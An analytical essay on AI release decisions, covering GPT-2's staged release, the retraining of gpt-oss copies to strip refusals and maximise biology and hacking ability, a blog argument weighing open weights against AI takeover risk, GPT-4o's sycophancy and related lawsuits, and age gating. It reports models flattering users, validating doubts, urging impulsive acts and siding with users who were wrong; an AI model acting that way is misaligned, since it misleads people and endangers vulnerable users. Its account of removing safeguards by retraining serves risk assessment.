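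OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped that few would do so at first, leaving time for discussion. In May it adopted the term "staged release" for its plan to publish larger versions over time and check the effects after each.

| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released | What OpenAI published around the same time |
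|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A report, and a template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's writing |

Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under contract, and two of them tested how people might misuse the model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles, some written by GPT-2, with a person picking the better attempts. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and found that it could produce consistent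 propaganda for each ideology.

Text generated by GPT-2 was hard to detect. OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate. If it misclassified 5% of genuine posts, a website that used it to check a million of them would wrongly flag 50,000. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

There was little sign of actual misuse, however. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the talk had declined by May. OpenAI couldn't monitor state agencies this way, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. Solaiman and colleagues also doubted that anyone could rule out misuse completely without making the model less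 flexible and so less useful, which is an early version of premise 2.

### What the delay achieved

The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2 may simply not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

The delay was also shorter in practice than OpenAI's timetable suggests. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs that month. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and says the students had never worked on language models before. So anyone could download a model much like the full GPT-2 about six months after the announcement, three months before OpenAI's final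 release.

OpenAI and the groups replicating GPT-2 coordinated poorly. The Brown team tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about technical details, without success, and OpenAI complained that it largely could not find out how far replications had got.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, machine-learning researchers criticised what they saw as deliberate hype about GPT-2, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's attempt to develop norms, even if the model itself was not especially risky. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called OpenAI's handling of the release a fear-mongering publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

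OpenAI attracted publicity that it could have avoided, but it also published results that made its position look weaker, such as the detector's error rate, and it released the full model within the year. A company interested only in attention would have had little reason to pay for nine months of studies.

Hugh Zhang made a better objection in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could fool people by erasing rivals from photographs because few knew this was possible, whereas most people now know about Photoshop. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

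This argument is fairly convincing for fake news but less so for spam, which wastes people's time even when they recognise it. It is also not a reason to publish a model that helps with dangerous biology, and Zhang would restrict such a model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that social media had made people more dependent on what they read online than when Photoshop arrived.

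The main lesson about staged release is that it depends on what other developers do. Each step also has to teach the developer something. The smaller versions of GPT-2 gave OpenAI some idea of how people would use the larger ones, but only because somebody was monitoring their use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. If developers choose, outside auditors might fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. OpenAI's contracts, for example, required partners to get its written approval before publishing, although it could refuse only on safety grounds.

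### gpt-oss: training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and its later flagship models private. In August 2025 it published two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it doesn't need expensive hardware.

Developers of open models had usually tested how often a model refused dangerous requests. This is a poor measure of an open model's risk, because people can retrain the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with every request and to become as good as possible at either biology or breaking into computer systems. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such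 a model from scratch.

The extra training easily removed the model's refusals. The public version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The retrained version refused almost nothing and scored above the human experts, with no loss of general ability.

The researchers then compared the retrained copies with o3, a leading OpenAI model whose weights were private, and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen).

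| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the others | About level with the best on two, slightly ahead on one, clearly ahead on one |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points worse | Not tested |
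| Break-ins to simulated networks | Neither succeeded without help | Not tested |

The copy trained on biology still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity training made little difference, mostly because the model failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Better general-purpose training would fix many of those failures, so the result would not last long.

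OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Outside experts also examined the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

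This was a much better test than counting refusals, but it could still have underestimated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple. They had also reduced the amount of biology in the model's original training data, by about half for some sources, with no noticeable effect on its abilities. This reduction was much smaller than the near-complete removal that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

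### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI based its decision on both absolute and marginal risk. The absolute risk seemed acceptable because the model stayed below the High threshold. The marginal risk seemed small because some open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities that anyone could download, without significantly advancing them.

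The finding on marginal risk depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added the Qwen and Kimi models when they came out partway through the tests. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell at that point, although gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous. After its release, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer.

OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the three largest versions, in order of size, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI gave the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to publish the full model. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, but the version in between was already public by then.

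Risk can accumulate quickly in the way Bengio and colleagues describe. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth of its current level, an increase every developer considers negligible. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times its starting level, and after 25 it is almost 11 times. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too.

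The marginal argument still holds for an individual decision, since withholding one more equally capable model deprives honest users of it and hardly slows criminals down. But it is not sufficient as a rule for all developers. A ceiling on absolute risk would stop the accumulation only if the first developer to reach it held back. Once one company has published a model above the ceiling, each of the others can correctly argue that its own restraint would achieve little.

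There is no shared ceiling of this kind. CFG, a Brussels think tank, noted in July 2025 that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal testing. The question was already becoming urgent because Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Why published weights end staging

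With a hosted model, the developer can reverse a stage of the release. If the first thousand users find a dangerous use, the developer can block it, add a filter or withdraw the model before the next thousand arrive. OpenAI could have stopped the staged release of GPT-2 at any point before it published the largest version, but it couldn't take back the versions that people already had.

The developer also loses the ability to see who is misusing the model. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. If the weights had been open, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI might not have detected them.

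A filter added later works only if the person running the model chooses to install it. A licence can forbid misuse but is hard to enforce. CFG points to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited this. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it for a harmless purpose.

The test of gpt-oss had to take the place of all these later corrections. But it could measure only the capabilities OpenAI elicited from the model in 2025, and the published weights will still be available when somebody finds a better way to retrain them.

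For this reason, it makes sense to offer a model online before publishing its weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists "structured access or staged release" among the controls that developers should use, along with independent audits and adversarial testing. Structured access, which means letting people use a model under conditions the developer controls, would let the developer discover misuse while it could still respond. It wouldn't show what attackers could do by retraining the model, so the developer would still need a test like the one for gpt-oss.

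CFG's proposal for tiers has a similar aim. Developers would open a model further only as they demonstrated its safety. Like the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it sensibly does so only for a step that can't be reversed. However, a single developer that ignores the tiers can undo much of their effect.

### How many months a refusal buys

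Keeping a model private protects the public from its abilities only until somebody publishes a similar one. For GPT-2, this took about six months. The gpt-oss test suggests an even shorter interval. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by August a retrained open model could roughly match it on the external biology tests. But OpenAI made both models, so developers without its methods might have needed longer.

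More broadly, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which CFG cites, found that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. The later estimate by Bengio and colleagues was under a year. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the leading closed ones.

A refusal to release therefore probably gains four months to a year. The gap in one dangerous ability can differ from the gap in general ability, so a developer should measure the ability it is worried about. A refusal may gain somewhat more time if rivals would otherwise have trained their models on the withheld model's answers.

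OpenAI suggested that a developer with a dangerous model could use that time to warn the operators of power grids and other essential services, or to give them early access. Security researchers do much the same when they keep a software flaw secret until the maker fixes it. A developer that refuses to release its model and tells nobody what it found wastes most of that time.

### The case for publishing dangerous weights anyway

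Some people would accept serious harm from open weights in return for other benefits. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a blog post from mid-2025, states this view most candidly. It considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and estimates that publishing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the post says killed around 30 million people. Raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by a third of a percentage point would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average.

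The author still thinks the benefits are probably larger. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain a model and study its internal workings, which helps them find ways to control future systems. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more people than the weapons would kill. For example, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by 0.01 percentage points would save 100,000 lives on average.

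The estimate of deaths is very uncertain, and the post gives no estimate of the benefit. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely should reach the opposite conclusion. The author calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for such releases, but advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against them.

One commenter doubted that safety researchers gain much from the largest open models, because the commenter had found little research using the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Researchers mostly used smaller models, which are cheaper to run and develop dangerous abilities later. If this is right, developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones private without losing much of the research benefit. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain, and had already acknowledged that it would shrink if companies gave outside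 safety researchers better access to their private models.

The author, however, expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can speed up AI research by about half, or copy themselves and keep running without human help. The same would probably be true once models could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons. Since open models follow closed ones within about a year, developers would have to agree to stop publishing weights soon after the leading closed models reached any of these points.

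## GPT-4o: warmth, flattery and users in distress

OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, removed the model from ChatGPT that August but restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many users valued the model's warm manner, but several bereaved families blame it in part for a relative's death.

### The update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

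OpenAI's training process partly caused the flattery. In one stage, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

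Results from OpenAI's standard tests and from a trial of the new version with a small number of users looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, which it later called "the wrong call". It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

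A small trial could hardly have detected rare harm anyway. OpenAI later estimated that about seven in every 10,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Any harm to those seven would barely change the average rating from all 10,000.

OpenAI could therefore remove the worst of the flattery within days. But Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT, died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so restoring the earlier version did not address the harm his parents allege.

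### Users who wanted the model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that the company soon brought the model back for paying subscribers. Some had grown attached to its style, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as people-pleasing. According to OpenAI (2026), subscribers said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model.

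OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't give danger as a reason. The 0.1% probably understates how many people liked the model, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it. Some of those who did choose it were upset enough to build their own substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

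### How many users were in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares for a typical week, and TechBriefly (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. Together they imply roughly these numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
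|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. Some of the flagged users may also be false positives. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for suicidal planning, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the total in that row. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

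Even accurate counts would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Any service with 800 million users has many who are suicidal for other reasons. In a US government survey for 2023, about 3.7 million adults, or 1.4%, reported having made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure covers a year and OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week, so they can't be compared directly, but OpenAI's figure is not obviously higher than one would expect if ChatGPT had no effect. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis.

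To find out whether the model makes people worse, researchers would have to compare similar people who used different versions of it, or none. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigning 981 people to different text and voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

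OpenAI could run a better study than anyone else. It already gives different versions of a model to randomly chosen users before a launch, and it could track signs of distress in each group along with thumbs-up ratings. The groups would have to be very large to detect a difference in something as rare as psychosis.

### Whether a model can be warm without flattering

Premise 2 of the argument for refusal holds for GPT-4o only if OpenAI could not have kept the warmth while removing the flattery. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) tests how the two are connected. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer answers with the same factual content, then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

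Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and it was also above average when the user said they were sad. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not the retraining itself.

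This is good evidence that making a model warmer in a simple way also causes it to make more errors. It isn't evidence that warmth and error are inseparable, because nobody trained the warm models to correct users at the same time. A good nurse can be kind to a frightened patient and still tell them they are wrong about their medicine.

It may be harder to give developers a reason to separate them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

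Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those given the flattering one were about 25% more convinced they had been right and about 10% less willing to make up. Yet participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the model again. A company that trains on users' ratings will therefore tend to get more flattery, as OpenAI did in April. These experiments concerned ordinary quarrels, so they don't establish what flattery does to someone with delusions.

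### How much later models improved

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit flattery had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 again, this time with help from more than 170 clinicians, and tested the updated model on difficult conversations.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests, earlier GPT-5 → October version |
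|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the better guide to the improvement over GPT-4o, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. By their count, about half of the undesired answers remained. The automated scores show a larger improvement, partly because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI's appendix to the GPT-5 system card explains that the company built the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. An older model is bound to score badly on cases chosen for its failures, so some of the gain would probably disappear on a fresh set of conversations.

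OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers in real use fell by 65% for mental health emergencies and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August version of GPT-5. All these figures measure the model's answers, not how many people recovered, got worse or died.

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He added that OpenAI had since mitigated the serious problems and would relax the limits in most cases. Two weeks later the company published its estimate that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. Both statements can be true, since a model can respond well to a suicidal person, but clinicians were still finding undesired answers in the new version.

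The trade-off may not be fixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones. It also reports improvement in conversations where the danger comes from the wider context, which is how a crisis often appears. But it gives no figures for flattery or emotional reliance, so it is hard to tell how much the behaviour people blamed on GPT-4o has changed since 2025.

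### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their claims are wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself, and that OpenAI had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

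OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

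A history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out that a chatbot made the danger worse. Neither do 100 referrals, if other answers in the same conversations encouraged him. But the referrals do make it harder to claim that the model simply ignored the risk.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has since introduced age prediction to identify users under 18, but this would not have protected the adults in these cases.

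A lawsuit from December 2025 concerns a victim who may never have used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. If the allegation is true, flattery can endanger other people as well as the user.

In their petition to have one court handle all the cases, the plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT's human-like mannerisms, its memory for personal details, its habit of affirming users' emotions and its availability at all hours. Many satisfied users would say they liked much the same features. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the petition in February, combining 12 suits, including the Raines'.

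The number of suits over ChatGPT had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is from the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 suits, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still appointing the lawyers who will lead it (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court.

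State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly accuse the company of false claims about safety, and they cite its models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that it tried to make users dependent. A state could win on that basis without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

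### Small benefits to many against grave harm to a few

Suppose the families are right about the cause and that OpenAI could not have removed the danger without losing the warmth. Whether it should have released GPT-4o to everyone would then depend on whether many small benefits can outweigh a few deaths.

On an aggregate view, small benefits to many users can outweigh deaths. If 800 million people each got enjoyment worth $1 a year from a warmer model, the total would be $800 million a year. US agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million when they compare the costs and benefits of safety rules, so the enjoyment would outweigh about 60 deaths a year.

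The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. Scanlon imagines a worker, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable. Likewise, no user who misses a pleasant chat has a complaint as serious as that of a user who dies.

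In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross defends adding up small benefits. He points out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people think it acceptable to keep a higher one for convenience. If that is acceptable, enough small benefits can sometimes justify deaths.

Scanlon can reply that driving only creates a risk of harm, whereas Jones is already suffering. Scanlon allows risky activities if people take reasonable precautions, because banning all risk would burden everyone too much. Releasing a chatbot is more like setting a speed limit than like leaving Jones under the equipment, since nobody knows beforehand which users will die. On this reading, whether a release is justified depends largely on OpenAI's precautions, and these were poor for the April update, which it launched despite its testers' doubts and without testing for sycophancy.

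Some of Scanlon's followers go further and judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If everyone can expect to gain more than they risk, nobody has a strong complaint, even if somebody later dies. This works for a vaccine with a rare side effect that could strike anyone, but less well for a chatbot, because some users are at greater risk than others. If a model caused 100 deaths a year among 800 million users, the average risk would be one in 8 million, which most people would accept for a product they enjoy. But if all the deaths occurred among the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, their risk would be one in 12,000, and they could object to it even if the average user couldn't.

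Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), adding up benefits only if each is large enough to matter when compared with the harm on the other side. Many people's lost limbs might together outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches could. By that standard, a suicide can be weighed against suicides that a chatbot's warmth prevented, but not against the pleasure of warmer chats. A lonely person might, for example, confide in a friendly chatbot, take its advice to ring a helpline and survive. The case for GPT-4o would then depend on whether its manner saved more people than it harmed, which OpenAI's counts of users in distress don't measure.

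## Character.AI and ChatGPT: age gating

After lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, Character.AI and OpenAI each placed restrictions on users under 18. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped minors from having open-ended chats with those characters. OpenAI let minors keep using ChatGPT but gave them a stricter version. Both approaches work only if the company can tell how old its users are.

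### Character.AI's ban

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat, in which a user and a character can talk about almost anything, by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the decision followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children, of which *Garcia* is the best known. Until the deadline, minors could chat for two hours a day at first and then for less. The ban removed the use most like a friendship, but minors could still make videos and stories with the characters.

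Character.AI had previously asked users for their date of birth, which Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned parents was easy to fake. The company now added its own model, which estimated a user's age partly from the kinds of character they chose to talk to. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, it combined this with other data from the site or from outside companies. An adult mistaken for a minor could prove their age to Persona, a company that checks identities.

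Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the age checks would work and about harms the ban didn't address.

Little is known about the ban's effect. There seems to be no public count of how many minors stopped chatting, passed as adults or moved to another chatbot. Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that a year later the company held data on about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Those minors weren't necessarily evading the ban, since they could keep an account for the permitted features.

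Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Dupré reports that the company had always struggled to make a profit and was spending heavily on computing and lawyers, so the ban isn't an obvious cause.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals the system may use: the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long the account has existed. The system can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. It can also change its estimate later, so an adult may be moved to the teenage version after months in the ordinary one.

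In its announcement, *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI promised to "take the safer route" if it was unsure of someone's age or had incomplete information. These users would get the under-18 version and could then prove they were adults. Depending on the country, Persona asks them for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI stops estimating their age once they have verified it, but verification isn't available for every account.

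Since August 2026 the stricter version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It is for users who say they are 13 to 17 or who the system estimates are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tighter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex. The model is also meant not to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

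The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, found serious gaps when it tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that no parent got an alert when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes one such case, in which a tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

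The testers were adults using new accounts, so alerts might work better for a teenager whose account has a longer history. Still, a parent who has just linked an account would reasonably expect the alerts to work from the first day.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor in all six categories of tests for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. But OpenAI ran those tests with the teenage protections switched on, so the results don't cover a 15-year-old whom the system has mistaken for an adult.

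### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Age prediction was also supposed to let OpenAI relax its rules for adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to verified adults. The company planned to limit this content to text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" in January 2026, The Decoder reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Staff worried mainly that users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that the age check would let some minors in, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. After two delays, OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely in March. It wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional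 attachment first, according to Android Authority. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

In this small case, OpenAI withheld adult mode from everyone partly because it couldn't reliably keep minors out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also describes objections from investors, and OpenAI was dropping other side projects at the time. The episode shows why the same error rate can be tolerable for one purpose and not for another. If the system mistakes a minor for an adult in ordinary ChatGPT, the minor still has the safeguards that apply to everyone, but in adult mode the same mistake would have given them sexual content.

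### How many people an age check gets wrong

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The best public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

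There is no comparable figure for adults the system mistakes for minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from some of them.

The two kinds of error are linked because such a system usually gives each user a score for how likely they are to be a minor, and the developer restricts accounts that score above a chosen cut-off. Suppose a service has 100 million minors and 700 million adults. In the table, the 12% in the middle row is the reported figure for ChatGPT, and the other percentages are invented.

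| Cut-off | Minors wrongly admitted | Adults wrongly restricted | Share of restricted users who are adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20%, or 20 million | 2%, or 14 million | 15% |
| Middle | 12%, or 12 million | 5%, or 35 million | 28% |
| Strict | 4%, or 4 million | 15%, or 105 million | 52% |

Moving from the middle cut-off to the strict one catches 8 million more minors and restricts 70 million more adults, or about nine adults for each extra minor. Because adults outnumber minors seven to one, even a low error rate among adults affects many people. Under the strict cut-off, most people in the teenage version would be adults.

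Appeals correct only the errors that restrict adults. If nine in ten of the wrongly restricted adults proved their age, the figure in the middle row would fall from 35 million to 3.5 million. The 12 million minors admitted by the system would have no reason to appeal, so their number would stay the same unless the system later changed its estimate. This supports a fairly strict cut-off, provided that appeals are easy and the teenage version is still useful to adults who don't appeal. The argument is weaker if many adults have no suitable document or don't want to show one to a chatbot company's contractor.

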